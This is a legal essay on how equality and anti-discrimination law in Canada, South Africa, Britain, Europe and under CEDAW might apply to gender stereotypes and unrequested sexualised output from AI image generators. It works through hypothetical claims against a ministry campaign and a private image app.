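The largest obstacle in Canada is that the Charter binds governments, while private companies make most image generators. Human rights statutes cover private employers, landlords and service providers. The leading test comes from *Moore v. British Columbia* (2012), in which a school district closed the centre that gave intensive help to pupils such as Jeffrey Moore, who had severe dyslexia. In service cases, a complainant must show that she has a protected characteristic, that she suffered an adverse impact with respect to the service and that the characteristic was a factor in that impact. The provider must then justify its conduct. In 2017, the Supreme Court refused to require complainants to also prove that the decision-making was stereotypical or arbitrary.

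South Africa's Constitution forbids private persons, as well as the state, to discriminate unfairly, and the Equality Act of 2000 puts this into practice. The Act binds both, although a separate statute covers most employment. It defines discrimination to include any practice, condition or situation that imposes a disadvantage on a protected ground. Associations can sue in the public interest.

| Law | Whom it binds | What the claimant has to show first |
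|---|---|---|
| Canadian Charter, section 15 | Governments | A distinction on a protected ground that imposes a burden or denies a benefit, and reinforces disadvantage |
| British Columbia's Human Rights Code | Public and private service providers, employers and landlords | For services, an adverse impact in which a protected characteristic was a factor |
| South African Constitution, section 9 | The state and, mainly through the Equality Act, private persons | Discrimination, which the court presumes to be unfair if the ground is listed |
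| South African Equality Act | The state and private persons | A prima facie case of discrimination |

### A ministry's careers campaign

Suppose a Canadian province's labour ministry illustrates a careers campaign for schools with 50 pictures it chose from the invented generator's output. Women appear in two of the 25 pictures of chief executives, engineers and electricians, and in 24 of the 25 pictures of nurses, carers and nursery teachers.

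The ministry's campaign is easier to challenge than the generator. It is a fixed set of pictures, and an official approved each one, so nobody has to estimate the distribution of the generator's outputs. The Charter applies to the ministry, and hiring an advertising agency would probably not change that, since in *Eldridge* (1997) the Supreme Court applied the Charter to hospitals because they were carrying out a government programme. The campaign's purpose also counts against the ministry, because it is meant to influence what young people consider doing.

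A claimant would argue that the campaign gives girls less encouragement to enter well-paid jobs. The ministry would reply that every pupil sees the same posters and can apply for the same training. The claimant would then need evidence of an effect. Under *Sharma*, the group's circumstances and the results in practice are both relevant. She could use statistics on pay and apprenticeships to show the group's circumstances. To show the results in practice, she could cite AlDahoul and colleagues' finding that six pictures of men shifted people's estimates of who does a job, but a court might object that the participants were American adults who answered within minutes.

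The ministry's own records could be better evidence. Suppose that girls made up 18% of the pupils who opened its electricians' page before the older photographs were replaced, and 15% afterwards. A researcher would need roughly 2,450 visitors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop, by the formula used earlier for a study of schools. A province could easily reach that number. A comparison with schools that kept the old photographs would be more convincing, because something else might have changed between the two periods.

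If the claimant proved an effect, the ministry would struggle to justify it, because it could choose other pictures at almost no cost. The ministry could also safely show mostly female engineers, because section 15(2) of the Charter protects programmes meant to improve the position of disadvantaged groups. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on that provision to uphold the fishing licence in *Kapp*.

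In South Africa, the claimant would have a better chance. She would argue that the campaign divides jobs by sex, which is a listed ground, and that it harms girls' dignity as well as their prospects. If the court found discrimination, the ministry would have to prove that it was fair. The hardest point would be whether a set of posters treats any actual girl differently from a boy.

A British claimant might not have to prove any effect on girls. Public authorities in Great Britain must have due regard to the need to advance equality. Fredman sees this duty as part of the fourth aim. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached it by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, although there was no clear evidence that it was. A ministry that never checked who appeared in its 50 pictures would be vulnerable to the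 same argument.

### A private image app

Suppose a company offers the generator as an app in British Columbia, and three women complain to the province's human rights tribunal. The first uploaded selfies and received pictures of herself undressed. The second paid for 40 pictures before she had enough that showed women as chief executives for a presentation. The third has never used the app, but she has seen its pictures online and objects to how they show women.

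The first complaint fits *Moore* well. The complainant is a customer, the app gave her a degrading result, and she can use men's avatars to show that her sex was a factor. She does not need to prove that the app worsened the position of women generally, as she might have to under *Sharma*.

The second woman also suffered an adverse impact, but a smaller one, and the company will point out that she could have typed "woman". She could reply with Fredman's argument that the company should bear the burden of its own default. *Moore* partly supports this reply, because the company would have to show that it could not reasonably have accommodated her. She would still need to show that her sex was a factor, since a man who wanted the same pictures would have faced the same burden.

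The third woman will probably lose because she received no service and so suffered no adverse impact with respect to one. British Columbia's code separately forbids publications likely to expose a group to hatred or contempt, but a row of male chief executives falls far short of that threshold.

She would have a more plausible case under the South African Equality Act. In *Sonke Gender Justice Network v. Malema* (2010), a campaign group sued the politician Julius Malema for suggesting to students that a woman who had accused Jacob Zuma of rape must have enjoyed herself, since she stayed for breakfast and asked for taxi money. An equality court found hate speech and harassment, even though the woman herself had not sued. It ordered him to apologise and pay 50,000 rand to a centre for abused women.

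An association could argue, by analogy with Malema's case, that an app which repeatedly shows women undressed degrades them as a group. The analogy is limited because Malema spoke about a real accuser and his remark conveyed a contemptuous generalisation about rape victims, whereas the app's pictures show imaginary women and make no explicit statement. Some of the Act's provisions also protect artistic and other expression. The claim would be strongest for unrequested nudity and weakest for the share of women in pictures of chief executives, which the court would again need a baseline to assess.

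### Is substantive equality too vague, or too political?

Critics object that substantive equality is indeterminate. In *Hugo*, the majority and Justice Kriegler both relied on dignity but reached opposite conclusions, and four unranked aims could leave a judge with even more freedom. The legal scholar Peter Westen went further in 1982, calling equality in general an empty idea that people should drop from moral and legal argument.

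Fredman points out that Westen's main target was the formula of treating likes alike. Applying it requires first deciding who is alike, and for centuries lawmakers thought that women and men were not. Formal equality therefore depends on outside values too. This is a good defence against the charge that substantive equality is uniquely vague, but it does not make cases easier to predict. The provider of the invented generator could not learn from Fredman's or MacKinnon's work whether 30 women in 100 pictures of chief executives would be enough.

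Another objection is that judges end up choosing social ideals, which is a job for elected politicians. Sun (2026), in *The Supreme Court may have just derailed the entire welfare system*, argues that after *Kanyinda* any marginalised group could claim a constitutional right to any benefit scheme. A judge who ordered a company to show more female chief executives would face a similar objection, and would also be telling a private company what to depict.

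MacKinnon replies that formal equality is political too, because it treats existing arrangements as neutral. A generator's defaults reflect someone's choice, and without a court the provider makes that choice. Canadian law also limits what judges can impose. *Sharma* confirms that governments have no general duty to remedy social inequality and may address it step by step, and legislatures can override section 15 for renewable five-year periods. The Oxford Human Rights Hub reports that politicians raised this option immediately after *Kanyinda*.

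These limits address Sun's worry better than the worry about depictions, because the override applies to legislation and not to a company's pictures. Courts are also poorly placed to redesign institutions. In *Emerging from the Shadows*, a study of the European Court of Human Rights, Fredman found signs of her first three aims in the Court's recent judgments but thought the fourth was the hardest for it. A judge could avoid choosing an ideal by ordering a provider to test its generator, publish the results and consult the people it depicts. A judge could go further and order the provider to stop adding revealing clothes when nobody has asked for them, without deciding how many chief executives should be women.

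## The treaty duty to eliminate gender stereotypes

The Canadian and South African tests require a claimant to connect the pictures with harm to herself or her group. The UN Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) imposes a duty that concerns stereotypes themselves. Article 5(a) requires states to take all appropriate measures to change the "social and cultural patterns of conduct of men and women", in order to eliminate prejudices and practices based on the supposed inferiority of either sex or on "stereotyped roles for men and women". A state can breach this duty even if no employer has turned a woman away and no woman has complained.

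### What Article 5 covers

CEDAW entered into force on 3 September 1981, and 189 states have joined it (Ortego, 2026, *CEDAW at 45*). Article 2(e) requires them to act against discrimination by "any person, organization or enterprise", which includes AI companies. Article 10(c) requires them to remove stereotyped ideas of men's and women's roles from education, in particular by revising textbooks. Unlike the EU's Goods and Services Directive, CEDAW does not exclude media content, advertising or education, so it covers the girl who came across the nurse pictures in a school presentation.

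It is less clear how a picture fits the wording of Article 5(a), which concerns conduct. A picture might be covered because it influences what viewers do, but showing this would require evidence about viewers that is hard to get. Alternatively, offering a generator that draws women as assistants might itself be a practice based on stereotyped roles. The text allows this reading because it covers "all other practices" of that kind, and the reading doesn't require proof that anyone believed the pictures.

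### Cook and Cusack's method

The standard legal method for working with stereotypes comes from *Gender Stereotyping* (2010), a book by the legal scholars Rebecca Cook and Simone Cusack. They define a stereotype as a generalised view of the attributes that members of a group have, or of the roles they play or should play. According to *Legal Experts' Opinion on Draft GR 41 on Gender Stereotyping* (Holtmaat, Timmer and colleagues, 2026), international lawyers often use this definition, as does the UN's human rights office.

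The method begins by naming the stereotype, because an unstated belief can pass for a description of the world. The invented generator's pictures of chief executives suggest that leaders are men, and its pictures of nurses suggest that caring is women's work. Cook and Cusack call these sex-role stereotypes and distinguish them from sexual stereotypes, such as the one expressed by the revealing clothes. They also recognise compound stereotypes, which combine gender with another trait, as with the subordinate characters named Maria in Shieh and colleagues' workplace stories.

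The next step is to identify the harm. Cook and Cusack ask whether applying the stereotype denies women a benefit, imposes a burden on them, or degrades or marginalises them. The first two questions resemble the Canadian test, under which most claims about depictions fail. But a stereotype can degrade or marginalise women without causing material loss, so the revealing clothes probably count as harm, and the row of male chief executives arguably does too.

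The last step is to link the harm to a duty of the state. States must themselves avoid stereotyping women, and they must act against stereotyping by private organisations. The labour ministry's careers posters would fall under the first duty and the commercial image app under the second.

For Cook and Cusack, stereotyping becomes a legal problem only when it ignores people's own abilities, wishes and circumstances in a way that denies them their rights.

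### General Recommendation No. 41

A committee of 23 independent experts monitors the Convention and publishes general recommendations on how to interpret it. At a public discussion in February 2025, the Committee's chair, Nahla Haidar, said that stereotypes create false beliefs, restrictive roles and discrimination (UN Geneva, 2025). The Committee later invited comments on a draft of General Recommendation No. 41, dated 4 March 2026 (CEDAW, 2026).

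Tolerance.ca's *Droits des femmes : un comité de l'ONU dénonce une offensive organisée* reports that the Committee's 93rd session opened in Geneva on 5 October 2026, and Ortego dates the adoption of the recommendation to that month. In her view, the recommendation recognises the organised backlash against women's rights and reinforces transformative equality, meaning equality that changes institutions and power relations. The consultation comments concern the March draft, which may differ from the adopted text.

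In paragraph 36 of the draft, the Committee tells states to name stereotypes, identify how they work, dismantle them and provide a remedy. This largely follows Cook and Cusack's sequence. The more specific advice covers several areas that equality statutes often leave out:

| Area | What the Committee recommends in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI | Rules that require the prevention, identification, mitigation and redress of gender bias and stereotypes; codes of conduct; women's participation in design and monitoring |
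| Media and social media | Legislation and oversight; data on how content spreads stereotypes; internal monitoring units |
| Advertising | Training for people who work in it |
| Companies in general | State regulation, self-regulatory mechanisms and channels for complaints |
| Schools | A legal ban on gender stereotypes; audits of the language and imagery in teaching materials |

In paragraph 32, the Committee lists generative AI first among the technologies in which it finds stereotypes. It attributes the bias to human input, algorithmic design and feedback. This explanation fits the PickScore experiment, in which the recorded preferences of app users led a generator to undress women. But for AI, the Committee cites only an earlier recommendation of its own and no measurements.

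The recommendations on AI concern procedures more than results. The Committee wants states to make companies look for stereotypes and correct them, but it does not specify how many of the chief executives depicted by AI should be women or what baseline an auditor should use. This leaves the hardest technical question open, though it makes the advice easier to follow in countries with very different workforces.

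### Is every stereotype a violation?

The draft defines the wrong much more broadly. Paragraph 9 counts "representations, images, or classifications" as stereotypes when they project a "simplified, selective, or false picture" of people's lives. In paragraph 11, the Committee reasons that all gender stereotypes contribute to discrimination and so amount to "a violation of women's human rights". If we read the two paragraphs together, a stereotyped image violates women's rights even if it affects no one who sees it.

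The word "selective" also means that accuracy is no defence, since pictures can match the workforce statistics and still give a selective impression of who leads.

Applied to the running example, the draft covers more than Cook and Cusack's method does:

| Output | Harm under Cook and Cusack's method | Paragraphs 9 and 11, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| 92 men in 100 pictures of chief executives | Arguably marginalises women | Violation |
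| 97 women in 100 pictures of nurses | Arguably marginalises women, but less clearly | Violation, even if viewers find the pictures flattering |
| Revealing clothes on 30% of working women and 4% of working men | Degrades women | Violation |
| The sentence "Men are more boring than women" | Little or none | Violation of women's rights |
| One picture of a female nurse | None by itself | Unclear |

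Paragraph 11 is too broad. The sentence about boring men is a gender stereotype, so the word "all" covers it, but it is hard to name a right of women that it violates. MacKinnon's test would exclude it, and so would Cook and Cusack's, because the sentence causes no harm.

Whether a single picture of a female nurse is a stereotype depends on how one reads paragraph 9, which refers to "generalized ideas, opinions, representations, images". If "generalized" applies to the whole list, the picture is not a stereotype, but a generator's tendency to draw nurses as women is. This is the better reading, because otherwise a hospital would violate women's rights by putting a photograph of one of its own female nurses on its website.

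Paragraph 11 also has a gap in its reasoning, because many things contribute to discrimination without violating anyone's rights. An unreliable bus service, for example, may keep mothers of small children from taking jobs across town without violating their rights. The premise that all stereotypes contribute to discrimination is also an empirical claim, and the experiments on viewers support it only for some pictures over short periods.

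Paragraph 11 can also be read more modestly. Article 5(a) obliges states to take appropriate measures, so a state breaches it by neglecting stereotypes, not whenever an AI generator produces a stereotyped picture of a nurse. On this reading, paragraph 11 identifies the stereotypes governments should work on and does not make individual pictures unlawful. That would be sensible, but the word "violation" would then be misleading.

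Calling every stereotype a violation of women's rights would weaken protection for free expression. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government restrict expression by law when this is necessary for certain aims, including respect for the rights of others. If every stereotype violated women's rights, a government would always have such an aim when it wanted to suppress a stereotyped story or cartoon. The author would then be protected only by the requirement that the restriction be necessary and proportionate.

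### Criticisms of the draft

Most of the criticism concerned other matters. Holtmaat and colleagues complained that a section with "definitions" in its heading defined neither gender nor stereotypes. They also wanted the Committee to declare that applying a gender stereotype "as such may amount to" discrimination, because lawyers often understand discrimination only as unequal treatment and so leave stereotyping outside the statutes. Their formula is narrower than paragraph 11, because "may" allows a court to ask whether a particular stereotype was wrongful. It is also more useful to a claimant, who could cite it to ask a judge to interpret an existing prohibition of discrimination more broadly.

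They also asked for a fuller account of structural discrimination, which individual victims can hardly change by suing. Like Fredman, they would place a positive duty on those with the power to intervene, including company directors. According to its *Submission to the CEDAW Committee's Call for Comments* (2026), the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, signed this opinion and also sent its own comments.

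Human Rights Watch (2026) did not object to the breadth of paragraph 11. It proposed adding that stereotypes help exclude women from many occupations and contribute to the pay gap, and elsewhere that they also harm men and boys. On AI, it asked for women to take part in all decisions about governing technology, but acknowledged that adding women is not enough. The invented generator illustrates this, because a company with many female engineers could still train it on the same skewed pictures.

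The sharpest disagreement was about the word "gender". Holtmaat and colleagues wanted a definition that includes transgender and non-binary people, and Human Rights Watch wanted the Committee to name the assumption that there are only two sexes as a cause of discrimination. The campaign group For Women Scotland (2026) replied that sex is a biological term and that Article 1 of the Convention protects women on that basis. Reem Alsalem, the UN Special Rapporteur on violence against women and girls, thought the recommendation should correct the introduction of terms that had not been debated, according to *Comentarios sobre el borrador final* (2026), a Spanish translation of her comments.

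This dispute affects who can rely on the recommendation, though it makes no difference to the pictures of the nurse and the chief executive. A state that follows For Women Scotland's reading could exclude from its duty much of the degrading output about non-cisgender people that Ungless and colleagues found.

*CEDAW Submission* (2026), by the women's rights organisation IWRAW Asia Pacific and several partners, raised concerns about how much discretion states would have over the recommendation and whether they would put it into practice. These concerns are serious in the case of AI generators, because a ministry could hold one meeting with AI companies, publish a voluntary code and report that it had followed the recommendation.

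*‘Women Are Mothers’ as the Worst Stereotype of All* (2026), published on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog two days before the date of the draft, asked whether a recommendation on stereotypes could combat inequality effectively. It quotes the legal scholar Frances Raday, who considers the stereotyping of women exclusively as mothers and housewives the most pervasive harmful cultural practice. If she is right, the pictures of nurses deserve as much attention as those of chief executives, because they repeat the association between women and care. In her essay on the same site after the adoption, Ortego calls the Committee's response to the backlash double-edged. She thinks parts of its recent practice echoed the language it opposes, and that it now has to build on the recommendation consistently.

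### Who can enforce the duty

Article 5(a) binds states, so a woman cannot use it to sue the company behind a generator. She might try to sue her government for tolerating the company's conduct. In 2010 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the Netherlands had to act against a small Calvinist party that barred women from standing for election, but the court relied on Article 7, which guarantees women that right. A judge would find it harder to enforce Article 5(a), because "appropriate measures" against stereotypes could cover a very wide range of actions.

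The United States, where OpenAI and Google are based, signed the Convention in 1980 but has never ratified it, so the duty does not bind the United States. Other countries can still regulate what those companies offer to their residents. The United Kingdom, where the developer of Stable Diffusion is headquartered, is a party to the Convention.

General recommendations are not binding law even for the parties, but they carry some authority. In *Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice said it should give "great weight" to the interpretations of a similar body, the UN Human Rights Committee. But in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), it declined to follow the UN racial discrimination committee's interpretation of "national origin". A government that dislikes paragraph 11 could therefore argue that the Committee has misread Article 5. Governments may heed the Committee anyway,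 and Ortego's *CEDAW, Gender, and Digital Governance in ASEAN* (2026) describes it as an emerging force in setting norms for digital economies.

Individuals can complain to the Committee only if their country has also joined the Optional Protocol, a separate treaty. Uzbekistan, for example, is a party to the Convention but was still discussing the protocol in November 2026, when the International Commission of Jurists held a seminar on accession (*Uzbekistan*, 2026). A complainant must claim to be a victim of a violation, and she normally has to exhaust the remedies in her own country first.

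The victim requirement restores much of the difficulty that Article 5(a) seemed to avoid. In *Vertido v. Philippines* (2010), the Committee found that a judge had acquitted a man accused of rape after relying on myths about how a real victim behaves. *R.K.B. v. Turkey* (2012) concerned a hair salon employee who lost her job after her employer accused her of affairs. The Committee found that the Turkish courts had examined her morals but not those of her male colleagues. In both cases, a stereotype had harmed the woman personally in legal proceedings. Someone who has only seen pictures of male chief executives can't show comparable personal harm, although a customer whom a selfie app depicted undressed might.

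The protocol also lets the Committee investigate grave or systematic violations without an individual complaint, unless the state opted out when it joined. The Committee used this power to examine Canada's response to the disappearance and murder of Indigenous women. The harm from a skewed image generator is unlikely to be as grave.

The most practical route is the Committee's review of the report that each state must submit at least every four years. Women's organisations routinely send the Committee their own evidence, and the tester could send her counts. She would not need to identify a victim, show that anyone lost a job or point to a statute that covers media content. The Committee could criticise the government and recommend changes, but it could not order anyone to pay damages or alter the generator.

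### What a state could do about generators

A government could start with the pictures it publishes, since no company's rights are at stake. It could require ministries to check AI-generated illustrations as a set before using them, which would have revealed the stereotyping in the labour ministry's careers campaign. Schools could apply the draft's advice on auditing teaching materials to generated slides and worksheets as well as printed textbooks.

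It could also pay for a regular public audit. Suppose a national statistics office tested five popular generators each year, using each one to make 200 pictures for each of 50 occupations. For each generator and occupation, the estimated share of women would have a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points. The 50,000 pictures would cost $2,500 at an assumed five cents each, though labelling them carefully would cost much more. The audit should also record clothing, posture and activity, which can't be measured by counting women.

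A state could require private providers to publish such results, accept complaints and correct sexualised output that nobody requested. *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (Hunt, 2026) reports a similar request from the UN's agency for women, which wants gender equality considered at every stage from development to governance. The Convention does not prescribe a baseline, so a legislature could openly choose one for depictions of chief executives after consulting the people affected. A judge cannot easily do this in a single case.

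An order to block revealing pictures would be a poor way to comply. In paragraph 38 of the draft, the Committee warns that measures meant to protect women can reinforce stereotypes or create new ones. Filters that rate women's bodies as racier than men's already do this, and a strict legal duty would give providers a reason to block harmless pictures of women even more often. A better rule would require the generator to draw a working woman in ordinary clothes when the user asks for that.

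## When the law has treated a depiction itself as the wrong

CEDAW obliges governments to act against stereotypes, but it gives a woman no claim against a company whose generator produced a stereotyped picture. Some lawmakers and judges have gone further by treating a depiction as a wrong in itself, even if nobody lost a job or a service because of it. Indianapolis made the boldest attempt in 1984.

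### Pornography as sex discrimination

Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted an ordinance that made pornography a form of sex discrimination. The mayor of Minneapolis vetoed it, but Indianapolis adopted a version. Its definition, quoted in *American Booksellers Association, Inc. v. Hudnut* (1985), covered "the graphic sexually explicit subordination of women, whether in pictures or in words". The material also had to have at least one of six features, such as presenting women as enjoying rape or showing them in "postures or positions of servility or submission or display", and artistic or political value was no defence.

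The ordinance banned four things: trafficking in pornography (making, selling or showing it), coercing people into performing in it, forcing it on someone, and injuring someone as a direct result of a specific work. A woman could complain of trafficking to the city's equal opportunity office "as a woman acting against the subordination of women". She apparently did not have to appear in the picture or prove a loss of her own. A rule like that would solve the problem of finding a victim, which defeats most claims about the invented generator.

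Even so, the ordinance would have covered few of the generator's pictures. The pictures of chief executives and nurses are not sexually explicit. Those with revealing clothes probably aren't either, although the city had deleted its definition of "sexually explicit" two months after passing the law. The picture of someone eating a pizza comes closest, because it showed a naked woman nobody had asked for. It might count as "display", but a seller had a complete defence to a trafficking complaint if that was the only feature present. A complaint about forcing might have worked better, since the user did not want the nudity.

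### Why the court struck it down

Booksellers, publishers, a video shop and a local reader challenged the ordinance, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. Judge Frank Easterbrook nevertheless accepted the city's account of the harm. "Depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate subordination," he wrote, and he linked women's subordinate status to lower pay, insults and violence. But he explained in a footnote that he accepted this account because he considered himself bound by the legislature's view of a disputed factual question, although he thought the studies conflicted and were very hard to interpret.

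He then used the harm as an argument against the city, reasoning that all these effects "depend on mental intermediation", meaning that the pictures do damage by changing what viewers think. Political speeches, religious ceremonies and television also work by changing what people think, and the First Amendment protects them however insidious they are. The ordinance also allowed very explicit pictures of sex between equals while banning pictures of submissive women, so the city had chosen between viewpoints. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 1986 without hearing argument, as the Media Coalition records.

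Under *Hudnut*, an American claimant's evidence of harm can also help the provider. To prove that the generator's pictures cause harm, she would cite experiments like AlDahoul and colleagues', which measured changes in viewers' beliefs. Those changes are what Easterbrook meant by mental intermediation, so the stronger her evidence of them, the easier it is for the provider to argue that the pictures are speech. A law requiring half of all generated chief executives to be women would face the same objection, because it would establish an official view of how the sexes should appear.

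Easterbrook left some room for narrower laws. A state may punish people who force someone to perform in a film, whatever the film's message. It may also help people avoid unwanted sexual material. He cited *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), which upheld a law allowing householders to stop sexual mail from a particular sender. That law was valid because the recipient, not the government, decided what was offensive. By the same reasoning, a state could probably require image generators to offer and honor a setting that excludes nudity. Such a law would help with the pizza picture but not with the pictures of nurses.

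Feminists were on both sides of the case. The *Brief Amici Curiae of Feminist Anti-Censorship Taskforce, et al* argued that the ordinance reinforced the idea that women are too fragile, and men too uncontrollable, to deal with sexual material without a censor. The CEDAW Committee has similarly warned that protective measures can create new stereotypes.

### The Canadian answer in *Butler*

Seven years later, the Supreme Court of Canada heard much the same argument about harm and reached the opposite result. Donald Butler ran a shop in Winnipeg that sold and rented hard-core videos, and prosecutors charged him under the Criminal Code's ban on the "undue exploitation of sex".

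In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that depictions of explicit sex combined with violence are almost always obscene. Depictions of explicit sex that degrade or dehumanise people are obscene if they create a substantial risk of harm, which includes predisposing men to mistreat women. Other explicit material is generally lawful unless its makers used children. The judges agreed that the ban restricted freedom of expression but found it justified, partly because of the threat to women's equality. LEAF, a women's legal organisation, had made that equality argument in a brief that MacKinnon helped write.

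The American and Canadian judges both accepted that pictures can shape attitudes towards women, and disagreed mainly about what follows from that. Easterbrook thought it showed why the government must not intervene, while the Canadian judges saw it as a reason to let the government act. The Canadian position is easier to hold under the Charter, because section 1 expressly permits reasonable limits on rights.

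*Butler* is relevant here mainly for its standard of proof, since the revealing clothes in the generator's images are not explicit sex and so fall outside the ruling. The Court accepted that a direct link between obscenity and harm might be impossible to establish, but allowed Parliament to act on a "reasoned apprehension of harm". Evidence too weak to win a case against a ministry's careers posters under *Sharma* could therefore be enough for a legislature to defend a law regulating sexualised output.

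*Butler* attracted the most criticism for how it was enforced. Within months of the ruling, Toronto police charged a gay and lesbian bookshop, Glad Day, over *Bad Attitude*, a lesbian magazine made by and for women. In *Little Sisters* (2000), the Supreme Court found that customs officers had long singled out a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver, holding up its imports, including titles that other shops received without trouble. The Court kept the *Butler* test but made customs prove that material was obscene. MacKinnon and Dworkin replied to the critics that officers had been seizing gay and lesbian books since long before 1992. That is true, but it does not help the ruling much, because a word like "degrading" gave these officers a new justification. A duty on providers to block "degrading" pictures would carry a similar risk, given how their filters already treat women's bodies.

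### Group stereotypes under the European Convention

The European Court of Human Rights has considered stereotypes under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Mustafa Aksu, a Turkish man of Roma origin, objected to a book about Turkey's Roma published by the Ministry of Culture and to two dictionaries, though none of the three mentioned him. The book described some Roma as living off theft, and the dictionaries gave "stingy" as a figurative meaning of "Gypsy".

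In *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that negative stereotyping of a group can affect its members' private lives once it "reaches a certain level", because it can damage their sense of identity and self-worth. Aksu, who is of Roma origin, could therefore complain about a book and two dictionaries as a member of the group. He lost because the judges read the book as an academic study whose author had not meant to insult anyone, and because the dictionaries had marked the offensive meanings as metaphorical. The Court added that a label such as "pejorative" would have been better, especially in a dictionary for pupils.

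A provider could cite the part about dictionaries to argue that its model also only records how people already talk and draw, but a dictionary is presented as a record of usage and can include a warning about a word. A user who types "a nurse" gets a picture of a woman, with no label explaining that this reflects a pattern in old photographs.

Two claims succeeded in 2021, nine years after *Aksu*. Volen Siderov, the leader of the Bulgarian far-right party Ataka, had portrayed Jews as conspirators and Roma as criminals. Two Jewish and two Roma Bulgarians sued him under Bulgaria's anti-discrimination law and lost in the Bulgarian courts. In *Behar and Gutman v. Bulgaria* and *Budinova and Chaprazov v. Bulgaria*, the European Court found that those courts had given too much weight to Siderov's freedom of expression and had failed to protect the four from discrimination in their private lives.

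The judgments list factors for deciding whether statements about a group reach the necessary level, and none of them has automatic priority. They apply to the running example as follows:

| Factor | Male chief executives and female nurses | Revealing clothes on working women | Siderov on the Roma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's size, homogeneity, vulnerability, history of stigma and position in society | Half the population and very diverse, but long excluded from top jobs | The same group | A poor minority with a long history of persecution |
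| Content of the stereotype | Men lead and women care | Women are there to be looked at | Roma are criminals and a threat |
| Form, context and reach | Pictures made on request, perhaps by the million | The same, but nobody requested the clothes | Speeches, interviews and broadcasts |
| The author's position and status | A company that can deny intending any message | The same | A member of parliament who led a party |
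| Effect on a core part of the group's identity and dignity | Slight | Moderate, and serious if the women are naked | Severe |

The depictions of chief executives and nurses would almost certainly fall short. They convey a stereotype about the whole group, and they may reach more people than Siderov did, but they contain nothing close to his hostility. Frequent unrequested nudity would make a more serious case. A claimant's strongest case would involve a small, stigmatised group, for instance if a generator drew a thief whenever someone asked for "a Roma man".

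Chatbots have produced text much closer to Siderov's. Hacker and colleagues report that Luminous, a German language model, completed the words "Muslims are" with "the enemies of humanity". They also describe a test in which Google's Bard wrote that men are naturally better suited to leadership. The row of male chief executives conveys the same message, but an explicit statement is easier to judge. However, the testers were trying to elicit harmful narratives, so few other people may have seen anything similar.

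None of this lets anyone sue a provider directly in Strasbourg. A claimant must first sue in her own state's courts, as the four Bulgarians did, and can then complain only that those courts failed to protect her.

### A comedian and the limits of discrimination law

Canada's Supreme Court took a narrower view in the same year. Jérémy Gabriel, a young singer with a condition that affects the shape of the head and face, had become famous in Quebec after singing for the Pope. The comedian Mike Ward made cruel jokes about Gabriel's appearance in a show he performed more than 200 times. Quebec's human rights tribunal awarded Gabriel $35,000.

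In *Ward v. Quebec* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. The majority thought Ward had targeted Gabriel for being a public figure, not for his disability. It also set a test for discrimination claims over someone's words. A reasonable person who knew the context would have to see the words as inciting others, on a protected ground, to vilify the targeted person or group or to detest their humanity, and the words would have to be likely to lead to discriminatory treatment. Hurt feelings are not enough, because the majority looked at the probable effect on the audience. The dissenting judges would have upheld the award because the jokes had exposed a disabled child to ridicule and deeply hurt him.

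A sentence that calls Muslims the enemies of humanity could meet the *Ward* test, but the generator's pictures cannot, because even those of women in revealing clothes do not encourage anyone to detest women. *Ward* therefore rules out most Quebec claims about depictions, at least where the defendant is expressing something.

That condition may matter for AI. The majority set a high threshold to protect freedom of expression. A customer whose selfie app undressed her in its avatars could argue that the company had sold her a faulty, degrading service, not expressed an opinion about her. If a tribunal agreed, it could apply the ordinary test for services from *Moore*, which she would have a good chance of meeting. A company that wanted the protection of *Ward* would have to claim the avatars as its own expression, which few companies would want to do.

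### The British rule on advertisements

The closest match for the running example comes from the advertising industry. Since June 2019, the British advertising codes have banned gender stereotypes in advertisements that are "likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence". The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a self-regulatory body, decides complaints. Nobody has to prove that a particular viewer suffered harm or that a woman was refused anything.

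The ASA published its first rulings in August 2019. One concerned a television advertisement for an electric Volkswagen. The advertisement, about how people adapt to change, showed two male astronauts, a male para-athlete doing the long jump and a woman sitting on a bench beside a pram. The ASA upheld the complaint because the advertisement directly contrasted men doing extraordinary things with a woman in a stereotypical caring role.

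Viewers also complained about an advertisement for Buxton water, which featured a female ballet dancer, a male drummer and a male rower. The ASA rejected that complaint. Ballet may be a stereotypical choice for a woman, but the advertisement showed all three as talented people who had worked hard.

The ASA's approach avoids the baseline problem. It looked at what the pictures suggested when viewers saw them together, without asking how many astronauts are men or how many people with prams are women. It considered what the men and women in the pictures were doing as well as how many of each there were. An auditor could describe the posing women in Chakraborty and colleagues' study in the same terms. If a British bank advertised with generated pictures of men at trading desks and women making coffee, the ASA could uphold a complaint without any statistics, and the bank could not excuse itself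 by saying that a machine made them.

The rule applies to advertisers and not to the generator. The ASA usually judges one advertisement at a time, so a company that ran 40 separate banners, each showing one male executive, might never show a forbidden contrast. The ASA can have an advertisement withdrawn and publish its reasons, but it cannot fine anyone. The system is easier to defend than a statute would be, because the industry consents to it and because advertisers usually have less freedom of expression than novelists or politicians.

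### Whose speech is it?

*Hudnut* protects a generator's pictures only if they legally count as speech, which no American court has settled. The best-known ruling on the question came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who used its chatbots, killed himself. The company had asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

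Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", WUFT (2025) reported, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. The defendants had compared their chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk* quotes Conway's objection that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech.

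The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her decision. Companies still use the defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a pending case in which a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

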